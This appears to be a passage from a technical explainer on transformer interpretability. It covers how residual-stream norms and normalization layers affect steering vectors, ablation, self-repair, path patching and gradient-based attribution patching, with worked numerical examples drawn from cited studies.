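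If each layer's total write is perpendicular to the stream, writes of constant length produce square-root growth in the stream's norm. Writes whose length is a fixed multiple $\rho$ of the norm produce exponential growth, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ per layer. The 4.5% growth per layer in GPT-2 XL would then require a $\rho$ of about 0.30. The model's actual writes are shorter than this, so they must point partly along the existing stream.

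For pre-norm transformers in general, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, derive limits on the growth. They work with the variance $\sigma^2$ of the activation's coordinates. When the mean of the coordinates is zero, this is the squared norm divided by the number of coordinates. For a model with $L$ layers they obtain

$$\Theta(L) \le \sigma^2_L \le \Theta(e^L)$$

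where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The norm therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of the depth and at most exponentially. The paper's abstract describes the growth as exponential, but the result proves only this range. It also assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which is not true of a trained model.

Sun, Song and colleagues trained a Llama-type model with 130 million parameters for 10,000 steps and found that the variance of the residual stream increased strongly with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports the same for models of several depths, including 16 and 32 layers. In those models, the variance of the blocks' outputs grew only moderately, and more in MLP blocks than in attention blocks. This suggests that much of the growth came from outputs accumulating in the stream rather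 than from the outputs getting larger.

If layer outputs grow more slowly than the residual stream they are added to, each late layer changes the stream's direction less. Sun, Song and colleagues measured the angle between the inputs to nearby layers, averaged over 256,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-7B the angle fell below 36 degrees after the 18th layer, and in Llama 2 13B it approached zero over the last third of the network. When they removed single layers from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, removing a deeper layer often made little difference to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, the deeper layers mattered more than the early ones.

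### Norms in current models

Norms can differ more between models than between layers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives the mean norm at the steered layer and the range of coefficients used for one model from each of three families. The last column shows the largest coefficient divided by the mean norm.

| Model family | Mean norm | Range of coefficients | Largest relative strength |
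|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,577 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | 772 | −400 to 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama | 35 | −10 to 10 | 0.29 |

A coefficient of 10 is 29% of the mean norm in the Llama model and 0.6% in the Qwen model. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the norm also grows with model size, yet researchers usually report coefficients in raw units. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) states that a fixed coefficient would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another.

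The residual stream's norm can also change quickly within a few layers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how fear-related steering affects judgements of danger, reports mean norms from about 244 to 391 across layers 22 to 24 of a vision-language model. The difference-of-means vectors at these layers have norms of 33 to 59, roughly a seventh of the stream's, so vectors taken from a longer stream tend to be longer themselves. Adding such a vector at its original length partly offsets the stream's growth, but scaling every vector to length 1 removes this compensation.

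*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) rescales the steering vectors for different behaviours so that all vectors at a given layer have the same length. This makes coefficients comparable between behaviours at that layer, but not between layers or models, because the scale of the residual stream still differs.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a sharper jump, from a norm of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model to about 188 at layer 24. The experiment multiplied each coefficient by the norm, so the added vectors were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24. The text became incoherent there, and the paper attributes this to the stronger push. However, the stream was also about 2.5 times as long, so the next block received the vector at the same relative strength. A better explanation may be that layer 24 lies at 92% of the model's depth, so few blocks remain to process the edit before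 the final normalization.

### Strength at insertion and dilution afterwards

A steering vector's relative strength in the next block depends on the residual stream's norm at the layer where the vector is added. Later blocks then add their own outputs to the stream, so the vector becomes a smaller part of the total.

The table separates these effects for a stream whose norm grows from 100 to 582 over 40 layers. It uses a fixed added vector and leaves out both the length this vector adds to the stream and any change in what later blocks write.

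| Point of insertion | Coefficient | Relative strength at insertion | Vector's length divided by the final norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 0.50 | 0.086 |
| End | 50 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| End | 291 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a coefficient of 50, the vector itself forms the same share of the final stream whichever layer the researcher adds it to. An early edit can still have a much larger effect, because many blocks read it at a higher relative strength and add their responses to the stream. Early and late edits also differ when both start at a relative strength of 0.50, because the late vector then forms almost six times as large a share of the final stream.

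An experiment on GPT-2 XL shows how the influence of older content declines. The experimenter limited each block's input to what a fixed number of preceding layers had written. As this number rose, the model's prediction error fell from nearly 9 towards its normal value of 3.14, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. The experiment may understate the importance of old content, because with a limit of 25 layers, the first 25 layers still receive their full input.

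That experiment removed ordinary content, whereas Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tracked added steering vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In each run they trained one vector at one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. They then subtracted the unsteered activation from the steered one at every later layer to see what the vector had changed there.

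The change had nearly the same direction for every token close to the point of insertion, but later blocks made it differ from token to token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has layers 0 to 27, the researchers added a vector at layer 0 and compared each token's change with the average change. The mean cosine similarity was 0.96 at layer 1, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.31 at layer 25.

At the last layer, the similarity rose again, to 0.57. The average changes there were also similar to one another regardless of which layer the vector was added to, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 for all layers except the last. Later blocks therefore convert early steering into other changes that still reach the output, so its effect does not simply fade as later writes dilute the vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so these values do not measure the dilution itself.

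### Two weak layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B

In the same experiments, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed much worse than those trained at neighbouring layers. The table gives the mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with sampling, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and with greedy decoding, where it always takes the most probable token.

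| Steered layer | Accuracy with sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| 26 | 36.9% | 39.6% |

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at each point between the MLP block of layer 24 and the MLP block of layer 25. A vector inserted just after the input normalization of layer 25 largely restored performance. They concluded that this normalization layer limits the steering vector's effect.

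The result shows that a steering vector can work well when it is inserted after the normalization layer. It does not show which part of normalization weakens the vector's effect. The layer might divide the vector by a large scale, its gain might suppress the useful directions, or the vector might overlap with the activation and partly cancel. Inserting the vector after normalization avoids all three problems, but it is also a different edit, because the vector enters only the input of layer 25's attention block and does not remain in the residual stream.

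A large normalization scale does not explain the dip by itself. Training determines the length of each vector, so a longer vector could in principle offset a larger residual stream norm. But the vectors start at zero, and training may end before they are long enough. The growth of the norm also doesn't explain why layer 25 works well, since a vector added to its output passes through the input normalization of layer 26. Llama 3.1 8B shows no comparable dip at these layers.

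Part of the loss may also come from less certain predictions. Accuracy at layer 23 is 14.6 percentage points lower than at layer 22 with sampling, but only 5.7 points lower with greedy decoding. A vector that raises the probability of the right token but leaves substantial probability on other tokens would produce such a difference.

### Variation between tokens

The norm also varies from token to token within a layer. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this in seven models, on text from ten collections that include web pages, scientific papers, stories and program code. Their measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. The table gives averages over the ten collections at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. "Instruct" and "it" mark models that were trained further to follow instructions.

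| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

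The first column compares tokens in the same position across prompts. In the Llama and Qwen models, these tokens have similar norms. The second column pools all positions of the prompt, and the variation is many times larger. Aparin and Gaintseva trace this mainly to the first few tokens. The first token in these models can have a far larger norm than the rest.

One such token is enough to produce these figures. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which the first has a norm of 1,000 and the other 99 have a norm of 10. The coefficient of variation is then 495%, and the mean norm is 19.9, almost twice that of an ordinary token. A researcher who sets the steering coefficient to half of this mean would steer the ordinary tokens at a relative strength of 1.0 and the first token at 0.01.

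For the Qwen model, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports a mean activation norm of 1,577 across all prompt tokens, including the fixed ones that open a chat prompt. The mean is only about 840 for the tokens that the model generates. A coefficient of magnitude 1,000 therefore has a relative strength of 1.19 on generated tokens, not the 0.63 calculated from the prompt average. If the activation is perpendicular to the steering vector, steering should turn it by 50 degrees instead of 32 and lengthen it by a factor of 1.56 instead of 1.18. The experiment measured a lengthening factor of 1.57.

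In most instruction-tuned models, the norms of generated tokens vary much less than those of prompt tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their standard deviation is 12.5% of the mean. If a token of average norm receives a relative strength of 0.5, a token one standard deviation below average receives 0.57 and a token one standard deviation above receives 0.44. If both of these tokens start with a concept score of zero, their scores rise to 0.50 and 0.41. A fixed coefficient therefore has a fairly even effect across the tokens these models generate. Its effect is far less even in the Llama base model, whose norms vary much more at later layers when it generates text freely.

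Unlike in the other models, norms in Gemma vary widely even for the last token of the prompt, with a coefficient of variation of 17% on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that the extra normalization Gemma 2 applies after each block causes this. The link isn't obvious, because that normalization cancels differences in the size of the blocks' raw outputs. The variation must come from the learned gains or from how much the blocks' outputs reinforce or oppose one another. In every model, the variation was smallest after the last block.

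These results qualify the claim in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) that norms concentrate in a thin shell across eighteen models, including Gemma models. The argument relies on the fact that high-dimensional vectors have almost the same norm if their coordinates are independent and normally distributed. With 4,096 coordinates, the expected variation is about 1%. The 6% to 9% variation in Llama and Qwen is several times larger, though still small. Gemma's 53% is hard to describe as a thin shell. The first token in Llama and Qwen also lies far outside any shell formed by the other tokens.

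### Massive activations and the normalization scale

The unusual norm of some tokens comes from massive activations, a few coordinates with values far above the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write extreme values into the same few coordinates of a few tokens. The values persist because the amounts later blocks write to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the output, one or more blocks remove them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and MLP blocks in total, block 14 introduces the massive activations, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

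Few tokens have these large activations because the MLP's response is almost quadratic. In Llama 2 7B, the output in each affected coordinate is roughly proportional to the square of the overlap between the block's normalized input and a particular direction. That direction is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they become large together, and only for tokens that align closely with it.

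Blocks near the output remove massive activations, which shows that blocks can cancel old content even though they read only a normalized copy of the activation. Massive activations are easier to cancel than most content because they make the whole activation nearly constant across prompts, so a block can learn one suitable write and repeat it.

Between their appearance and removal, these coordinates inflate the normalization scale. If the rest of the activation has norm $r_0$ and one coordinate has the value $M$, the total norm is

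$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{r_0^2 + M^2}$$

Suppose the ordinary content of an activation with 4,096 coordinates has a norm of 64, which corresponds to a root mean square of 1. A perpendicular steering vector with a coefficient of 32 then has a relative strength of 0.5. If one further coordinate has a value of 1,000, the normalization scale rises from 1 to 15.7, and the vector's relative strength falls to 0.032. In the normalized copy, with every gain set to 1, the steering vector's length falls from 28.6 to 2.0.

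The ordinary content shrinks by the same factor, from 57.2 to 4.1, so the steering vector is still half as long as it. But both are small beside the massive coordinate. A block that depends mainly on the massive coordinate barely responds to the edit.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) finds that a normalization layer's gain often shrinks a massive coordinate right after that coordinate has increased the scale the layer divides by. To test this, the researchers trained models with an extra learned multiplier before RMSNorm. In one coordinate, the learned multipliers were 7.19 before normalization and 0.06 after it, so the coordinate strongly affected the scale but had very little direct effect on the block. When this happens, the block's whole input becomes smaller, including the steering vector, because the gain removes most of the coordinate that made up most of the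 norm.

Some coordinates are large for every token, such as coordinate 304 in one of the models in *A Unified View*. If such a coordinate accounts for half of an activation's squared norm, the rest of the activation, its ordinary content, has only 0.71 of the total norm. A steering vector with a relative strength of 0.5 is then 0.71 times as long as the ordinary content. The same vector can therefore affect two activations with the same norm differently, depending on how much of that norm lies in a few coordinates.

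Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, provide direct evidence that massive activations control the size of later writes. In a video diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, not a language model, they edited one massive coordinate at selected tokens and measured what the next block added there. Setting the coordinate to zero raised the writes to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size. Setting it to 2.5 times its maximum reduced them to 0.50 times their normal size for attention and 0.52 for the MLP. The MLP writes at other tokens hardly changed, as expected from a normalization layer that treats each token separately.

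This is compatible with the view in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a coordinate can grow very large with little effect on the next block, because the effect saturates. In the example above, raising the coordinate from 1,000 to 2,000 turns the activation by less than two degrees, while setting it to zero changes the direction almost completely. Even the small turn can matter if the gain suppresses the massive coordinate, since the remaining content halves in size.

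### The same coefficient on two tokens

The effect of a given steering strength depends on both a token's norm and its starting concept score. For example, a researcher might add the same steering vector, with a coefficient of 60, to two tokens at one layer. The first token has a norm of 60 and a concept score of −0.1, and the second has a norm of 180 and a score of 0.2. The coefficient of variation of the two norms is 50%, close to the value for the last prompt token in Gemma.

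For the first token, the component along the steering direction rises from −6 to 54 and the norm rises to 80.5, so the new concept score is $54/80.5$, or 0.67. For the second token, the component rises from 36 to 96 and the norm rises to 200.8, so the new score is $96/200.8$, or 0.48. The first token now has the higher score, even though it initially pointed away from the concept and the second already pointed towards it.

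The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation with norms that vary by only 8%, as in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The mean norm, starting scores and coefficient are unchanged.

| Norm | Relative strength | Concept score before | Concept score after | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | −0.1 | 0.67 | 47.9° |
| 180 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 17.0° |
| 110.4 | 0.54 | −0.1 | 0.41 | 29.8° |
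| 129.6 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 22.5° |

Steering narrows the gap between the tokens' scores from 0.30 to 0.15 without changing their order when their norms are similar, but reverses the order when their norms are very different. Bringing both tokens in the pair with similar norms to a score of 0.5 would take a coefficient of about 40 for the shorter activation and 66 for the longer one.

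## Patching and ablation when the normalization scale changes

Patching and ablation can change an activation's norm even though they have no steering coefficient. The next normalization layer then divides everything else in the residual stream by a different number. Deleting one component can therefore increase the contributions of other components, even when their outputs are unchanged. The size of this effect depends on what the researcher swaps.

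### Three kinds of swap

Activation patching is also called interchange intervention or causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It covers edits that affect the norm in very different ways.

Patching the whole residual stream at one position also restores the clean activation's norm. The next normalization layer therefore computes the same scale as in the clean run, and its output at that position is identical too. Any remaining difference between the runs comes from attention to other positions, which still hold corrupted activations.

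Patching a single component's write can change the norm of the residual stream. Suppose an attention head's write has a norm of 60 in the corrupted run and 30 in the clean run, and both writes are perpendicular to the rest of the stream, which has a norm of 80. Replacing the corrupted write with the clean one reduces the stream's norm from 100 to 85.4, so after normalization, later blocks receive the rest of the stream 1.17 times larger. If the two writes have the same norm and the same dot product with the rest of the stream, the scale does not change.

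**A state moved between layers or models** may have the wrong norm for its new position. In GPT-2 XL, where the norm grows 4.5% per layer, a state of norm 100 moved up 30 layers replaces one with a norm of about 375. The first block there still normalizes it to the usual size, but a perpendicular write of length 30 turns it by 16.7 degrees, compared with 4.6 degrees for the usual stream. The new layers therefore quickly displace the moved content. A late state moved to an early layer is too long, so the new layers' writes turn it too little. The mismatch can be even larger between models. The mean norms reported for a Qwen and a Llama model, 1,577 and 35, differ by a factor of 45, and a map that translates directions correctly would not remove that difference unless it also rescales.

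In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) successfully moved activations from one layer to another. Their model had to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the right name, and backup name movers in later layers do so mainly when the name movers are missing. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too. The heads read a normalized copy of that stream, so a mismatch in norm could not prevent this first response.

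In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved residual states of Llama 3.1 8B to arbitrary points in a low-dimensional projection and followed them through the next 12 attention and MLP blocks. The states drifted back towards their original positions when they were moved at early layers, but drifted elsewhere when they were moved at later layers. The growing norm may contribute to this, but the experiment changed the states' direction and length together, and Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary.

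### An ablation that looks like compensation

Suppose the residual stream just before the final normalization layer is the sum of an attention head's output, with norm 60, and a perpendicular vector of norm 80 that contains everything else. The stream's norm is $\sqrt{60^2 + 80^2} = 100$. Setting the head's output to zero reduces this norm to 80. The normalization scale falls by the same proportion, so the rest of the stream enters the unembedding $100/80 = 1.25$ times larger.

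Suppose that the correct next token has a logit of 6.0, of which 2.0 comes from the head and 4.0 from the rest. If the scale stayed fixed, removing the head would lower the logit to 4.0. With the change in scale, the logit falls only to $4.0 \times 1.25 = 5.0$, a drop of 1.0 instead of 2.0. A researcher could mistake the smaller drop for compensation by other components, even though they all write the same vectors as before.

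If the head had contributed only 1.2 of the 6.0 logits, ablating it would have left the logit unchanged, because $4.8 \times 1.25 = 6.0$. If it had contributed 0.5, the logit would have risen to 6.9. The head would look harmful, although it had been raising the correct token's logit.

The change in scale depends on how the head's write overlaps with the rest of the stream and on what replaces it. Common replacements are zero, the head's average output, and a resampled output recorded on unrelated text. The table keeps the norms at 60 and 80 and varies the cosine between the write and the rest of the stream. In the last column, a resampled write with the same norm, perpendicular to the rest of the stream, replaces the original.

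| Cosine between write and rest | Norm before the edit | Rest of the stream after zero ablation | Rest of the stream after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 113.5 | 1.42 times larger | 1.13 times larger |
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.25 times larger | unchanged |
| −0.3 | 84.4 | 1.05 times larger | 0.84 times as large |

Zero ablation shortens the residual stream vector unless the ablated component's output points strongly against the rest of the stream. Resampling replaces that output with one from another input, which restores most of the lost length. It therefore changes the normalization scale only when the original output and its replacement align differently with the rest of the stream.

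After an ablation in an earlier layer, each later block also receives the remaining content 1.25 times larger, at least until new writes dilute the difference. A neuron whose weighted sum was 2.0 now has a sum of 2.5, so its output changes. This change may again be caused only by the scale.

### Self-repair in trained models

Interpretability researchers noticed that models appeared to compensate for ablations, an effect called self-repair, before anyone measured normalization's role in it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the model's most likely token.

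Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair in single attention heads on ordinary text rather than on one narrow task. They tested models including several sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 7B. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they generally used a million tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on other text and recorded the logit of the correct next token.

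They compared the change in this logit with the head's direct effect, which is the part of the logit that comes straight from the head's write, with the normalization scale of the unedited run. If nothing compensates, the logit should change by as much as the direct effect does:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

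The contribution of normalization is easiest to derive for a head with no blocks after it. Pythia models offer such heads, because the attention and MLP blocks of each Pythia layer work side by side on the same stream. Nothing but the final normalization follows a head in the last layer. Let $S$ be the normalization scale of the unedited run and $S'$ the scale after the ablation, let $u$ be the unembedding direction of the correct token with the gain merged into it, and leave out constant shifts. If the ablation adds $\Delta w$ to the final stream $h$, the new logit is

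$$\text{logit}' = \frac{u^{\top}(h + \Delta w)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

because $u^{\top}h/S$ is the old logit and $u^{\top}\Delta w/S$ is the change in direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With the numbers of the worked example, this is $0.25 \times 6.0 - 1.25 \times 2.0 = -1.0$. The self-repair can also be written more compactly:

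$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

The second bracket is the correct token's logit, computed from the edited stream at the old scale. When the stream gets shorter, self-repair through normalization is positive only if this logit is positive. Rushing and Nanda centre the logits to average zero over the vocabulary, so the rest of the stream must already give the correct token an above-average logit. If the logit is below average, the smaller scale lowers it further.

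Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. We would expect this ordering if the head's output tends to align with the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda offer the same explanation, that when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too.

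Even small changes in scale matter, because the logits are large compared with the effect of one head. If $S/S'$ is 1.02 and two tokens differ by 10 logits, the change in scale widens the gap by 0.2. For comparison, a direct effect above 1 counts as significant for a head in many of these models. In another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's direct effect was positive. In one head of GPT-2 Small, however, all three types of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

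To measure the total contribution, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP blocks and attributed the remaining self-repair to the final LayerNorm. On each token they expressed this remainder as a fraction of the ablated head's direct effect, cut off values below 0% and above 100%, and averaged. The average was about 30% across many layers and models.

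The paper sometimes describes this figure as a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, self-repair is 0.5. If normalization contributes 0.3, it accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the self-repair. The cut-off also affects the result, since the fractions took extreme values without it. Rushing and Nanda point out that they could get the same average if normalization overcompensated for the head on 30% of tokens, and they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise estimate.

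The calculation may also miss part of the effect because it isolates only the final normalization scale. When an earlier normalization layer divides by a smaller number, later heads and MLP blocks respond to the larger input, and this response counts as their repair.

Part of the remaining self-repair was unrelated to length. Some neurons in the last MLP block respond to the head's output by writing in the opposite direction. If the head adds 1.0 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied strongly between tokens, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain it.

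### A later test with matched swaps

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of opposition accounts for most of the compensation. They studied how four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families classify statements as true or false. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the classification.

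Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers moved their activations in steps between the values for the two partner statements. They write $\lambda = 1$ for the unedited value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. At each step they measured how much a later neuron or weight direction $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Within this range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

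$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the direction $r$ opposes the core neurons more strongly as their signal grows. Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions already oppose the core in the unedited model and that ablation merely releases this opposition. Changes in the normalization scale explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

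The signs of the contributions suggest that normalization played only a small role in this experiment. As the signal in the core neurons reversed, one neuron in Gemma went from lowering the verdict score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. A change in the final normalization scale multiplies contributions by a positive factor, so it cannot change their sign on its own.

The 4.5% figure is consistent with the earlier 30% because the two experiments make different edits and their percentages have different denominators. Swapping one or two neurons' activations between nearly identical sentences probably changes the stream's norm very little, whereas ablating a head removes or replaces its entire output to the stream. The share of compensation that comes from normalization therefore depends on the edit, and researchers can check it in each case by recording $S/S'$.

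### Frozen and recomputed scales

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into contributions from each component. This works because the final stream is a sum of the components' writes, provided that the normalization scale stays fixed. The method therefore divides every write by the scale from the unedited run, called the frozen scale. The alternative is to subtract a write from the stream, recompute the scale for what remains, and take the difference in logits.

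The two-part stream from the worked example gives these results:

| Part of the stream | Contribution with a frozen scale | Fall in the logit on removal, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Head's write, norm 60 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Everything else, norm 80 | 4.0 | 2.67 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 3.67 |

The frozen contributions add up to the logit and show how the model's output in this run divides among its components. Because removing either part enlarges the other, the recomputed values do not add up to the logit. They show what the output would be if one write were absent and the others stayed the same. A full ablation, in which later blocks respond to the change, would give a third value.

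Freezing the scale works for decomposing an existing prediction, such as ranking heads by how much each adds to one token's logit. Predicting the result of an edit requires recomputing the scale, because the edited model will compute its own. Recomputing is also necessary for components that act mainly by increasing the norm of the residual stream. For example, a neuron that writes a large vector in a direction the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero adds almost nothing to the logits when the scale is frozen, but its effect on the scale shrinks every logit and makes the model less confident.

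The same choice arises in path patching, in which a researcher changes what one component sends to one later component and holds everything between them at its original value. If the normalization layer in front of the receiving block recomputes its scale, the block gets every other component's write at a new size, and the measured effect of the path includes information that never travelled along it. In the worked example, a neuron that reads only the part of norm 80 goes from 2.0 to 2.5 when the head's write is removed from its input and the scale is recomputed. With a frozen scale it stays at 2.0, which is the right answer if the aim is to learn whether the neuron uses what the head wrote.

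Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching, freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation to keep an edited model closer to its normal operation. Freezing, however, can give activations an abnormal length. With the scale frozen at 100, the remaining stream of norm 80 has a length of $0.8\sqrt{d}$ before the gain and shift, instead of the normal $\sqrt{d}$. A frozen scale therefore isolates a path but does not necessarily make the edit more natural. Resampling from similar text keeps both the writes and the scale closer to values the model normally produces.

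Freezing the normalization scale from the unedited run is a mistake when patching the whole residual stream. If a clean activation of norm 50 replaces a corrupted one of norm 100, dividing by the old scale makes the normalized clean activation half the size it should be.

### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every site, which is slow when there are many sites. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a faster estimate from the gradient. With $f$ for the measured output, such as a difference between two logits, and $a$ for the activation at one site, the estimated effect of patching that site is

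$$\Delta f \approx \left(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_a f$$

where the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimate for all sites at once. Nanda calculated that this would be about 30,000 times faster for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He proposed it as a way to find candidates that researchers then check with real patches. In his tests it worked reasonably well for small activations such as head outputs and badly for whole residual streams.

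Normalization layers offer one explanation for this difference. The gradient replaces the curved response of a normalization layer with its Jacobian, which ignores any change along the activation. Kramár and colleagues worked out the error for a model that does nothing except divide an activation by its norm. Give the original activation a norm of 1. Split the patched-in activation into a part $x$ along the original and a part $y$ perpendicular to it, so that its norm is $R = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. In these two coordinates,

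$$\text{true output} = \left(\frac{x}{R}, \frac{y}{R}\right), \qquad \text{gradient estimate} = (1, y), \qquad \text{frozen-scale estimate} = (x, y)$$

The frozen-scale estimate goes back to a proposal by Nanda to treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The error of each estimate is its distance from the true output:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{gradient}} = \sqrt{2 + y^2 - \frac{2(x + y^2)}{R}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{frozen}} = \lvert R - 1 \rvert$$

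The following table applies these formulas to six patches. For comparison, reversing an activation completely moves its normalized copy by a distance of 2.

| Norm of the patched-in activation | Angle to the original | Error with the gradient | Error with a frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10° | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 10° | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 60° | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 60° | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 90° | 1.00 | 0 |
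| 0.8 | 90° | 1.02 | 0.20 |

If the original and patched-in activations have the same norm, the frozen scale is exact and the gradient's error is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The error is largest when the two activations point in opposite directions. The whole change then lies along the original activation, so the gradient estimate is zero even though the normalized activation reverses.

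The gradient is usually more accurate for small patches. If a patch lengthens the activation by 5% without changing its direction, the normalization layer cancels the change. The gradient correctly predicts no effect, but the frozen-scale estimate predicts that all contents grow by 5%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing the scale should help when researchers patch whole residual streams, which can have similar norms but very different directions. Unless $x$ exceeds 1, the frozen-scale estimate always has the smaller error at angles above 60 degrees. Freezing would often make the estimate worse for the neurons and heads that most of their work concerns. They left testing on real models to later research.

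In experiments on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues identified two other causes of serious errors. One is saturated attention: when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to a query or key have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if the actual patch would redirect the attention entirely. They corrected this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In an example with Pythia-12B, this produced most of the improvement for attention components.

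The other cause is cancellation, where a component has a large direct effect on the output but later components counteract most of it. The total effect is then a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in either can make an important component look irrelevant. Self-repair creates this situation, so attribution patching can overlook components that later blocks compensate for.

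### Models fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm

Removing a model's normalization layers would show how much of these errors they cause. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) showed that this is possible. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

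The researchers replaced each token's standard deviation with one constant, the average standard deviation at that point in the network. This makes the normalization layer a linear map, so an edit can no longer change the scale. Replacing all the normalization layers at once broke the models, so the researchers replaced one at a time and trained the model further after each replacement. An extra training objective kept the standard deviations of different tokens similar. For comparison, they trained copies with LayerNorm in place for the same number of steps.

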